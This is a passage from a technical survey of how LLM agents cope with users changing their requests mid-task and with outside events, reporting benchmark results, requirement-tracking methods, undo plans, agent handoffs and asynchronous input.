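| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 40.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 | 38.4 |
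| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 | 36.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 38.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 36.0 |

Even the scores for a single message look low because 42 of the tasks are graded with partial credit, and models rarely or never get full marks on them. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of those 42, so its 63.2% comes from solving 79 of the other 83.

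The harder conversations were also longer. To check whether length caused the drop, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, then added messages confirming that nothing had changed until the conversation was as long as one with real changes. The model's average score, counting partial credit, was 0.734, compared with 0.778 when the request was the only message and 0.469 when the request changed along the way. Length alone therefore explains little of the overall loss. On maths, however, the model scored 0.667 in both kinds of long conversation. There were only 21 maths problems, and the result differs from what Tack and colleagues found with GPT 5.1.

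Agents also made errors other than following old instructions. When users withdrew a requirement, agents often did leave it out of the final answer. In tool-use tasks, a common mistake after a user replaced a value was to put the new value in the wrong place. For example, a flight agent might enter Paris, the new destination, as the departure city.

### Changes that the user considers and rejects

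A user might ask, "Would Paris be cheaper?" and then decide to stay with London. The request hasn't changed, but the context now contains another city. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tested this with 414 tasks and eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In some conversations the user proposed a change and accepted it, and in others the user rejected the same proposal.

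| How the user presented the task | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All in one message | 91.7 |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4 |
| With two extra questions about one requirement | 51.0 |
| With a proposed change that the user accepted | 49.9 |
| With a proposed change that the user rejected | 47.4 |

Rejected proposals did slightly more harm than accepted ones. In one maths problem, a worker earned $0.80 per task and the user suggested $0.90, then wrote, "That revision does not work for me." GPT-5.6 Luna still used $0.90. The rejected value appeared in 60% of the answers that became wrong after a rejected proposal, and the old value appeared in 31% of those that became wrong after an accepted one. Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in effect.

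By far the largest loss came from spreading the task over several turns, before anyone proposed a change. This is consistent with the length test by Zhang and colleagues, because their long conversations began with the complete request. But in the experiment by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 lost only three points in maths from two reveals, so the effect of revealing a task gradually varies greatly with the model and how researchers divide the task.

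### Summaries and requirement lists

Many harnesses shorten a long conversation by summarising it. Zhang and colleagues tested two of these harnesses and their own system, StateForge, on the medium-difficulty conversations. All scores are for Qwen3.5-122B and include partial credit.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The final request in one message | 0.778 |
| The full conversation | 0.367 |
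| A running summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 |
| A compacted history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 |
| The full conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The full conversation and the true final requirements | 0.549 |

Neither kind of summary reliably helped. A summary can accurately record that the user asked for London and then for Paris, but leave the model to work out which applies. It can also keep the Southwark hotel but drop the reason for choosing it, so that the hotel looks like a settled decision. Discarding the old messages doesn't work either. In all 22 comparisons in *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark of search requests, models that saw only the last turn did worse than models that saw the whole conversation, because earlier turns contained conditions that still applied.

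StateForge uses a language model to update a list of the user's active requirements after each user message. This tracker keeps the user's own statements separate from conclusions drawn from them. When it removes a requirement, it also removes the conclusions that depend on it. The harness places the list just before the user's latest message. A second tracker records the required output format, and a final check can make the model try again if its answer doesn't match that format.

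StateForge recovered about a quarter of the 0.411 points lost in conversation. Giving the model the true requirements recovered about 44%, so errors in the tracker's list explain only part of the loss. The model could still see the old messages and its own earlier answers, which may have misled it even when the list was correct. Tack and colleagues found a similar limit when they restated the correct current intent to GPT 5.5 at every turn. Its score on database queries with task switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored on the original requests.

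StateForge's gain may not come from the list itself. In a later run, Zhang and colleagues compared it with two prompts that had the model recap the conversation, giving each method the same number of model calls and the same token budget. StateForge scored 0.428 and the recap prompts scored 0.403 and 0.441. With 125 tasks, these differences are too small to show which method is better. A careful recap of what still applies may work as well as a formal list, though a list is easier for a user or a program to inspect and edit.

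Removing obsolete facts seems safer than telling a model to ignore them. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose long-term memory contained obsolete facts. Telling the model to ignore these facts only reduced the rate of unsafe actions from 43.1% to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which facts were obsolete. Filtering them out before the model saw them reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 runs.

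The evidence is mixed on whether to tell a model which requirements the user has withdrawn. *StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a correct list of the formatting rules in force. Adding the withdrawn rules, under a heading that said not to follow them, raised the rate at which the model followed them to 38%. The rate was 13% with no list. *Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) found that a one-sentence note about a withdrawal helped another 8-billion-parameter model write code without the old rule, but the note had about a third of the effect of compiling the active rules into a new specification. An agent's harness can keep withdrawn items in a log for the user and leave them out of the list it gives the model.

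Stronger models may need less of this help. When Zhu increased the number of rules from two to eight, the smaller model's rate of following a withdrawn rule rose from 1% to 40%, while two stronger models almost never made this error. But those rules were very simple, and the frontier models in IntentFlux still did badly on full tasks.

### Smaller trackers and trained models

The tracker can be smaller than the agent. With the 122-billion-parameter model as the agent, a 9-billion-parameter tracker scored 0.399 and a 122-billion-parameter one scored 0.428, a difference within the margin of error. Trackers of 2 and 4 billion parameters scored clearly lower. Zhang and colleagues then trained a 2-billion-parameter tracker on its own attempts, with guidance from a stronger model, and the combined system's score rose from 0.266 to 0.445.

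They also trained a 35-billion-parameter model to track changes to the request in its own reasoning, without a separate tracker. Its score on changing requests rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on complete requests fell from 0.745 to 0.718. Chen and colleagues used a related method, training a copy of a model that sees the whole conversation to give the same answer as a copy that sees the complete current request. Average accuracy over four models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, but Qwen3-8B's maths accuracy after a rejected proposal fell from 38% to 23%.

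Tracking requirements and following them are partly separate skills. When Llama-3.1-8B was prompted to list the active rules before each response, its list was completely right in only 0.3% of turns. Varshney and Yadav trained it until the list was right in 92% of turns, but it then followed withdrawn rules 26% of the time, up from 11% before training, perhaps because it had become better at following rules in general. They then trained it on pairs of its own responses, marking the ones that followed a withdrawn rule as worse. This lowered the rate to 4% and left the accuracy of the list almost unchanged. The two stages together also lowered the model's score on a standard test of single instructions from 72.5% to 66.0%.

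### How realistic the simulated users are

Nearly all of these experiments used scripted or simulated users, which let researchers repeat the same change with many models. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 customer-service tasks, and 31 language models played customers in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which were more cooperative and gave more details at the start. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

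*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users overstated an agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. A simulator can also bias results towards one agent, and *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) found that three existing sets of checks missed this bias even when it changed the agents' ranking. IntentFlux is less prone to this bias because a fixed plan determines every change and automatic checkers mark most of the answers. In a sample of 100 simulated messages, 96 expressed the planned change correctly.

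Such an audit can't show whether real users would express the change so clearly. "Wait, I need to correct that" signals a revision, but a real user may just write "Paris" or complain about the London hotels. Some newer simulators draw on records of real work. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a simulated developer starts with incomplete instructions, inspects the agent's code and requests revisions. This setup roughly halves the strongest models' success rates. Annotators couldn't reliably tell the simulated conversations in *SWE-Together* (2026) from real ones, although its simulated user can't interrupt the agent during a turn.

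Real users also change their goals less often than these tests suggest. Baumann and colleagues classified the users in their coding sessions by behaviour. Users who redirected the goal partway through accounted for 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. Users more often corrected the agent's work in detail while keeping the same goal. A session with one revised detail might not count as a change of goal, so these figures don't show how often users revise requirements. But conversations with two revisions and two switches in seven turns are best read as stress tests.

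### When to confirm a change of mind

If the user writes "Make it Paris instead", the agent should update its list of requirements without asking whether the user is sure. Other messages are less clear. "What about Paris?" may be a request for information, and "Could we do Saturday?" may apply to the flight, the hotel or both. The agent should treat such messages as proposals and keep the current requirements until the user confirms a change.

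The agent needs a clear decision from the user before it buys a non-refundable ticket. Until then, it can look up flights to both cities and show the user the prices. If the new requirement conflicts with one that is still active, such as when no morning flight goes to Paris on Friday, the agent should also ask the user how to proceed.

*Repair as Representational Work* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, proposes a visible list of requirements that the user can edit. Each entry shows the turn it came from and enters the list only after the user confirms that the agent's output satisfies it. Waiting for that confirmation would be too slow for a booking agent, which needs to follow a clear instruction as soon as it arrives. But showing where each entry came from would help the user notice that the £150 limit dates from the London plan.

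The agent can report a change and check the doubtful part in one message: "I've switched the trip to Paris and dropped the Southwark hotel. I've kept Friday morning and the window seat. Does the £150 hotel limit still apply?" The user's reply may also help the model. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-122B on deliveries, travel and other tasks that required tools. Its average score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the user's request changed. The score was 0.720 when the simulated user restated the complete final request before the end, but the share of tasks with full marks was 19% in all three conditions.

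## Handling a new instruction in the middle of the work

While an agent is still planning, updating its list of requirements may be enough to handle a change of mind. Once it has paid for a ticket or sent an email, it also has to deal with what it did under the old request. It can do so in five steps:

1. Stop at a safe point. The agent should start nothing new that has effects outside its own notes, but let a tool call that is already running finish. If it breaks off a booking call halfway, it won't know whether the airline took the money.
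2. Update the list of requirements.
3. Sort the finished work into things to keep, change and undo, according to which requirements each one depended on.
4. Check what has already taken effect outside, in the airline's or hotel's own records where possible, and find out what undoing it would cost and by when.
5. Make a new plan from the present situation, and ask the user before any step that loses money they haven't agreed to lose.

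### A new destination after the flight is booked

Suppose the agent has bought a £140 ticket for the 07:30 from Edinburgh to London. It has picked a hotel in Southwark but not booked it. The user now writes, "Make it Paris instead."

| Finished work | Depends on London? | Effect outside | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:30 ticket | Yes | Paid; cancelling costs £30 until 6 pm | Undo, if the user accepts the fee |
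| Choice of the Southwark hotel | Yes | None | Drop it and search in Paris |
| Email to a client in London about the visit | Yes | Sent | Send a correction |
| Taxi to Edinburgh airport | No, only on the departure time | Booked | Keep, or change the pick-up time |
| Passenger details | No | None | Keep |

The agent should look for Paris flights before it cancels anything, because the user may prefer London if Paris is full. The user may not know that the change now costs £30, so the agent can then ask one question: "I've already bought the London ticket, and cancelling it before 6 pm costs £30. There's an 08:10 to Paris for £120. Shall I book that and cancel London?"

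*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a system for agents that operate apps through their screens. TaskVM classifies actions as reversible, compensatable (a second action can offset their effects) or irreversible. Sending the email is compensatable, because the agent can't unsend it but can send a correction. TaskVM builds its undo plan only from the log of actions the agent completed, and it shows the user which effects it can't reverse.

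### How well agents absorb a new message

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They first ran each agent on an altered request. They then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted a message that restored the original request, and let the agent continue. The message added a missing detail, corrected a wrong one or withdrew an unnecessary one.

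The paper measures the share of tasks solved within $k$ actions of the message. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty. The other five models also made most of their gains in the first ten actions. The table gives final success rates in percent, calculated from the paper's counts. The first number in each pair is for runs that never received the message but were judged against the same final request.

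| Model | Detail added | Detail corrected | Detail withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 → 55 | 2 → 54 | 30 → 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 → 44 | 4 → 41 | 26 → 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 38 | 5 → 37 | 18 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12 → 30 | 2 → 26 | 16 → 30 |
| Qwen3 | 8 → 27 | 1 → 26 | 20 → 28 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8 → 22 | 2 → 18 | 13 → 19 |

Corrections made the most difference, because an agent working from a wrong detail almost never reached the right answer. Withdrawals made less difference. Opus solved 30% of the withdrawal tasks without learning that the user had dropped a condition, although Zou and colleagues intended every message to be necessary. Either many of the dropped conditions didn't affect the answer or the agent ignored them, so this part of the test is weaker.

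In another test, the first request had several faults, and up to three later messages corrected them. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with no message to 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message supplied information the task needed, so the rise doesn't mean that interruptions help. DeepSeek V3.1's success rate fell slightly with the third message, from 21.2% to 20.6%.

Failed runs also used more tokens after the message. On tasks that an agent failed both with and without the added requirement, the message made Haiku write 2,624 more tokens on average, Sonnet 1,128 and Opus 351. Without the message, Haiku averaged about 3,900 tokens per task. Since most successes came within ten actions, a harness could have the agent report back to the user if it is still stuck long after that.

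InterruptBench's main limit is that its messages never invalidate earlier progress. In one example, an agent comparing walking and driving times learns that the trip starts somewhere else. It has to edit the "From" field and recalculate the route, which is easy to forget but involves nothing to cancel or refund. This limit may also explain why Opus did better with late messages (57% at the 80% mark) than with early ones (47% at the 20% mark).

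That benchmark tested models from 2025. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested newer ones on 181 web tasks in which users add or replace requirements, sometimes on a condition such as "if daytime flights cost more than $150 extra". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met every requirement in 43.1% of tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 42.5%, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36.5% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 28.2%. A DeepSeek model also judged the results, so DeepSeek's narrow lead is weak evidence that it performs better.

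They sent each message when the agent reached a particular stage, such as having seen the search results. The first such stage came 57% of the way through a run on average, close to the fixed 60% point that InterruptBench uses, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points. A message sent at a fixed point can therefore reach one agent before its search and another after it.

InterruptBench also has no runs in which the agent knew the final request from the start, so its scores don't separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of handling the change. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 tasks with added requirements, both revealing the requirements gradually and giving them all at the start. Revealing them gradually improved the result in 32% of cases, worsened it in 28% and left it unchanged in 40%, though the agent usually took more actions.

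### Tests of undoing

DynaRev barely tests undoing either, because its users replace preferences such as colour or price but never the destination. *EgoUseBench* (2026) comes closer with a shopping task in which a follow-up can change what the user needs after the agent has filled the cart. The agent passes only if the final cart holds the right items in the right quantities, with no extras, so it has to remove any items the user no longer needs. But emptying a cart is free, and the score ignores mistakes that the agent corrects before the end. Scoring an agent that bought the wrong ticket and then got a refund would require a stricter test that also counted the lost fee.

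Two common software remedies, restoring a saved copy of the system and running a prepared reverse action for each step, don't work well in such cases. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of recovery methods, left both out of its main comparison because an agent can't restore a remote payment service from a saved copy, and the tools in the test came with no prepared reverse actions.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Even that count combines three abilities: correcting a stored fact, undoing a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. An agent could replace "London" with "Paris" in its memory and still leave the user with a London ticket. Little evidence so far shows how reliably agents undo work that has been paid for or published when the user changes their mind.

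### Taking over interrupted work

Sometimes a different agent has to continue the work because the session ended or the harness switched models. The new agent then has to find out what its predecessor did. *Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 software repairs and gave the unfinished code to three successor models. Some successors received only the files. Others also received the predecessor's full log, a free-form summary, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test results and remaining doubts.

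Each cell below gives the share of repairs solved and the median number of events, meaning the successor's actions and the tool results it received.

| Successor | Files only | Full log | Summary | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 46.4%, 99 | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42.5%, 49 | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3%, 175 | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

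Any record of the earlier work saved a lot of effort, but the gains in solved repairs were smaller. With notes or summaries, these gains were statistically significant only for Devstral. The solved rates also overstate how well the successors did, since at 61 of the 181 points the code was already correct and they only had to avoid breaking it. Where the repair was unfinished, successors with only the files solved 14% to 24%, and the best kind of record raised this to between 24% and 28%.

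*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit on 1,039 tasks. Structured information about the state of the work helped all six receiving models find relevant evidence in the code and helped most of them continue the task.

In *Handoff Debt* the goal never changed, so a successor agent never had to decide what to undo. If a user changed the destination of a trip, the notes would need to record what each piece of work was for, whether it had taken effect in an outside system, and how to reverse it. A useful entry would be "07:30 to London, bought for the old destination, £30 to cancel before 6 pm, user not yet asked." KC and Budathoki told successors to treat the notes as historical evidence and check the files themselves. A booking agent should likewise check the airline's record before cancelling, in case its predecessor has already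 done so.

### Receiving a message during reasoning

In an ordinary agent loop, a message that arrives while the model is reasoning waits until the model answers or calls a tool. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes AsyncLLM, a system that removes this wait without retraining the model.

A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for every new token. AsyncLLM divides this memory into blocks, for example one for the request, one for private reasoning and one for the reply. Several processes can run at once, each writing to its own block and reading the others in a chosen order. When the user writes "Make it Paris instead", the system processes those words and adds the results to the memory. The model can use them for its next token, and its earlier reasoning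 stays in place.

The difficulty is that inserting text changes the position of everything after it. Many models encode position by rotating vectors. If $\rho(q,i)$ is the vector for the current token, rotated for position $i$, and $\rho(k,j)$ is a stored vector rotated for position $j$, the attention calculation depends only on the distance between them:

$$\langle \rho(q,i), \rho(k,j)\rangle = \langle \rho(q,i-j), k\rangle.$$

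AsyncLLM can therefore keep the stored vectors unchanged and adjust the rotation of the current one. Some newer models also have layers that compress the whole history into a matrix $S$. For these layers, AsyncLLM stores two matrices per block, $A$ and $B$, such that processing the block changes the state from $S$ to $SA + B$. It can then combine blocks in a new order without reprocessing their text. The result still differs slightly from what the model would have computed by reading everything in sequence, because the model wrote its earlier reasoning without the information about Paris.

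The method extends *Asynchronous Reasoning* (Yakushev, Babina and colleagues, 2025), which tested where to put the message. Adding the message only to the request worked well if it arrived early. Later messages worked best when the system copied them into all three blocks. A short marker announcing new input worked less well than the full text.

Both papers used maths problems with a missing or wrong detail, which the user supplied or corrected while the model was reasoning. In the 2025 tests, accuracy was below 5% without the user's message. With an early message, it was nearly as high as when the problem was complete from the start, but it fell the later the message came. The 2026 paper found the same pattern with newer models, and with 513 images that changed while the model was processing them.

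AsyncLLM's clearest gain was in speed, on 34 tasks that involved watching system logs for faults. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary agent that read each log to the end solved 21 tasks and averaged 8,452 model steps. The asynchronous agent solved 19 and averaged 3,837 steps, while an ordinary agent that could answer early solved 16 and averaged 6,641. None of these tests had a user redirect an agent that had already spent money.

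### Waiting, continuing or restarting

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, paused models during maths and programming problems and inserted a correction into their reasoning. Late corrections lowered accuracy by up to 60%. Many errors came from what the paper calls self-doubt, where the model questioned the correction and returned to the original problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that the user had provided the correction, solved this on easier maths but only partly on harder problems. A harness should add such a sentence only to messages that come from the user, because otherwise the model could treat text on a web page as a user's instruction. Continuing after the correction usually took fewer tokens than restarting.

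Restarting also did badly in DynaRev. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to compare six ways of handling a change, and scored each by the average share of requirements met.

| What happened when the request changed | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued with the new message | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| Continued with all instructions rewritten as one request | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| Cleared the history, kept the open web page | 0.648 | 53.6 |
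| Cleared the history, kept the page, rewrote the request | 0.663 | 52.8 |
| Cleared the history and restarted the browser | 0.586 | 59.7 |
| Cleared the history, restarted the browser, rewrote the request | 0.525 | 61.5 |

The limit of 100 actions per run put restarted agents at a disadvantage, but they also repeated work they had already done. Restarting after a purchase is even more dangerous, because an agent with no history may have no record of the London ticket.

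In the tests where a user supplied a missing or corrected detail, neither paper on asynchronous agents compared its method with waiting for the next step. For a booking agent, waiting is probably good enough if the harness checks for new messages just before it runs any call that is hard to undo. If "Make it Paris instead" arrives while the model is still reasoning about buying the London ticket, the harness can hold back the purchase and show the model the message first. This wastes perhaps a minute of reasoning. Asynchronous input is more useful when the model reasons for many minutes or has to react to events as they happen. It still needs the same check because, as Yakushev and colleagues warn, a fast process may act before slower reasoning can stop it.

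## Noticing that the outside world has changed

A user who wants Paris instead of London will normally tell the agent. The customer who buys the last seat at 07:30 won't, and neither will the airline that alters its booking system overnight. How an agent can learn of an external event depends on the trace it leaves:

- Some changes arrive as a message. The airline emails the user that the 07:30 now leaves at 07:50, and the harness passes the email to the agent.
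- Some are visible only if the agent looks again. The seat has gone, but the search result in the agent's context still lists it.
- Some show only as worse results. The flight search starts returning yesterday's fares, and the only sign is that more bookings fail.

### Notifications and re-reading

Notifications take almost no effort while nothing is happening, and they arrive soon after a change. But somebody has to set them up, and the absence of a notification is poor evidence that nothing has changed unless the sender has committed to reporting every change. For example, airlines email passengers when a departure time changes, but not when other people buy seats.

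Re-reading a source at regular intervals catches changes that nobody announces. The agent learns of a change half an interval late on average, and many of the reads are wasted because nothing has changed. The agent can instead re-read once, just before an important step, when an error would do the most harm. However, if a seat it plans to book sold twenty minutes earlier, it may have spent that time arranging a taxi and a lunch around the booking.

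A harness can combine these methods. A small program repeats the flight search every few minutes and adds a message to the context only if the result has changed. The model then doesn't have to check for changes itself, and it uses no tokens on searches that find none.

### When a re-read pays

Suppose that seat data changes every $\tau$ minutes on average and that a change is equally likely at any moment. If the agent read the data $t$ minutes ago, the probability that it has changed since then is

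$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}.$$

Let $L$ be the loss from acting on old data and $c$ the loss from re-reading. The agent should re-read if $L \times P(t) > c$. This is the same value-of-information rule as before, applied to checking the seats again instead of asking the user a question.

If seat data changes every 30 minutes on average, acting on old data loses 20 and a re-read costs 0.5, the rule gives:

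| Age of the data | Chance of a change | Expected loss | Re-read? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 9.5% | 1.90 | Yes |
| 30 seconds | 1.7% | 0.33 | No |

The two sides are equal at about 46 seconds. For the last morning seat in the earlier example, which had a 5% chance of selling each minute, the limit would be about 30 seconds.

$L$ should include only the loss that a re-read would prevent. If the airline's system rejects bookings for seats that have already been sold, acting on old data may lose very little. A change that makes no difference to the booking, such as a fare rising by £1, shouldn't count. The agent also has to estimate $\tau$, for instance from how often its own searches have returned different results.

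Data also gets older while the agent reasons, so the agent should do most of its reasoning about which flight suits the user before its last search. The data may then be only a few seconds old when the agent books.

Regular re-reading needs a different calculation, because its benefit is to stop wasted work early. Suppose the agent loses $h$ for each minute it works from an outdated fact. If it re-reads every $T$ minutes, and $T$ is well below $\tau$, its average loss per minute is about

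$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{hT}{2\tau}.$$

The first term is the overhead of the reads and the second is the loss from finding out late. The total is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2c\tau/h}$. With the same seat data and a loss of 0.3 per minute of misdirected work, the agent should check every 10 minutes. If nothing else depends on the seat, $h$ is zero and a single check before paying is enough.

### Bold and cautious agents

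Checking the environment again helps only if the agent is prepared to change its plan based on what it finds. But reconsidering a plan takes time, a trade-off researchers studied long before language models existed. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot in a world that changes unpredictably while it works. The robot earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear, and researchers can adjust both the robot and how fast its world changes.

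*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compares two kinds of agent in a simplified Tileworld. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, while a cautious one reconsiders at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, since they gave up hopeless goals sooner and took new opportunities.

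Both agents follow a policy that their designer fixed in advance. In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, had the agent decide at each step whether to reconsider. Their agent treats thinking as one more action, $d$, and estimates its value as

$$U(d) = \Delta(d) - \text{TC}(|d|).$$

Here $\Delta(d)$ is how much better the revised next action is expected to be than the planned one, and $\text{TC}(|d|)$ is the penalty for the time that thinking takes. The agent reconsiders only if thinking looks better than carrying on. In the Tileworld, it outperformed agents with a fixed policy. But Schut and Wooldridge assumed that the agent already knew how its environment changes and that this pattern stayed the same, which they acknowledged was a demanding assumption.

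A flight agent needs a new plan when an email reports a cancellation, but not when it reports a new departure gate. An LLM agent could in principle reconsider its plan at every step, because the model rereads its context before each call, but several of the experiments below show that it often continues with its existing plan.

Delegation can keep an agent from learning about a change in time to act on it. In many systems, an orchestrator, the agent in charge of the whole task, gives each part to a sub-agent and revises the instructions only after the sub-agent has finished. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit on how often such an orchestrator can learn of a change in time. Suppose a sub-agent needs 40 steps, and knowing about a change is useful only within 8 steps of when it happens. If the change is equally likely at any step, the orchestrator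 learns of it in time only when it happens in the last 8 steps, so the chance is at most 8/40, or 20%.

The POrchestra system lets a sub-agent pause at any step to report its progress, its evidence and the revision it requests. The orchestrator can then change the sub-agent's goal, tools or budget, or stop it. On three benchmarks, POrchestra raised task success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest alternative. But these benchmarks included research and software tasks in which better coordination may help even if nothing outside changes. The sub-agent still has to notice a change before it can report it.

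### Gaia2, where time passes while the model thinks

In most benchmarks, the environment changes only when the agent acts. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment that also changes on its own. It simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, and runs on the team's own simulation platform, Agents Research Environments. People wrote 800 of the benchmark's 1,120 scenarios, and the other 320 are modified versions of these.

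Each scenario contains a schedule of events, such as an incoming email. An event can occur at a set time or after another event, for instance when a friend replies a few minutes after the agent writes to her. The simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, so an event can occur while the model is reasoning. The harness holds notifications of these events and adds them to the context just before the next model call.

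A separate setting determines which events produce notifications. By default, the agent is notified of important events but learns of lower-priority ones only by checking. Event timing appears to be reliable. *SCLATE* (2026), which moved Gaia2 scenarios to another platform, compared deliveries on both platforms and found that the median difference between scheduled and actual delivery times was at most 0.9 seconds, and no event was off by more than 2 seconds.

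Five groups of scenarios test separate abilities:

- Execution requires a long series of changes, such as updating many contacts.
- Search requires finding and combining information.
- Ambiguity includes requests that are unclear, contradictory or impossible.
- Adaptability requires a response to later events. In one task, the agent must update the calendar if a friend suggests another time for a property viewing.
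- Time sets deadlines. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who is ordering a cab and orders one itself if nobody answers within three minutes.

The modified scenarios form two more groups. Noise adds random tool errors and irrelevant events, and Agent2Agent puts other agents in charge of the apps. The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each model solved in a single attempt, averaged over three runs. The labels after GPT-5 give its reasoning effort.

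| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Time | Noise | Agent2Agent | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 79.6 | 51.9 | 40.4 | 0.0 | 35.4 | 17.9 | 42.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 60.6 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 8.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 64.2 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 28.3 | 24.6 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 18.1 | 17.5 | 7.3 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 25.8 |
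| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 26.2 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 5.2 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 18.2 |

As GPT-5's reasoning effort rose from minimal to high, its Execution score more than doubled, but its Time score fell from 5.2% to zero. Its Agent2Agent score was highest with low effort, and its other scores rose at each step. To find out how much slowness lowered the Time scores, Froger and colleagues repeated the Time scenarios as though the models generated output instantly. GPT-5's score with high effort then rose from zero to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's score without extended thinking rose from 8.1% to 26.7%.

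GPT-5 had therefore been too slow for the additional Time scenarios it solved with instant answers, but nearly two-thirds of the Time scenarios remained unsolved even then. Some of those need several actions within a short window, which is hard for a harness that makes one call at a time. Froger and colleagues recommend quick, shallow reasoning for routine steps and deeper reasoning only for steps that need it.

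### Newer Gaia2 scores

All of these models date from 2025. In June 2026, Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* still had GPT-5 (high) in first place and no entries submitted after September 2025. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent scores. It translated four of the groups into other languages and also ran them in English. The English scores below count a scenario as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

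| Model | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.1 | 95.6 | 71.6 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | 92.4 | 41.4 | 58.8 | 68.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.8 | 94.3 | 42.8 | 55.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2 | 86.9 | 44.4 | 51.2 | 62.2 |

The 82.7% isn't comparable with the earlier 42.1%. GPT-5 (high) already averaged 60.3% on these four groups with one attempt, and extra attempts can raise a score a lot. A model that solves 40.4% of scenarios on each try could solve up to $1 - 0.596^3$, or 79%, in three tries. The harnesses also differ. Claude Opus 4.7 is clearly ahead of the other models in its own table, but these figures don't show how much agents have improved at responding to events. Caciolai and colleagues left out the Time scenarios, so the effect of slow reasoning on newer models is still unknown.

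Gaia2's checker may also be too strict. It compares the changes an agent makes with an expected list, and Caciolai and colleagues found that it can fail an agent for a harmless mistake that the agent then corrects.

### Seeing something useful and ignoring it

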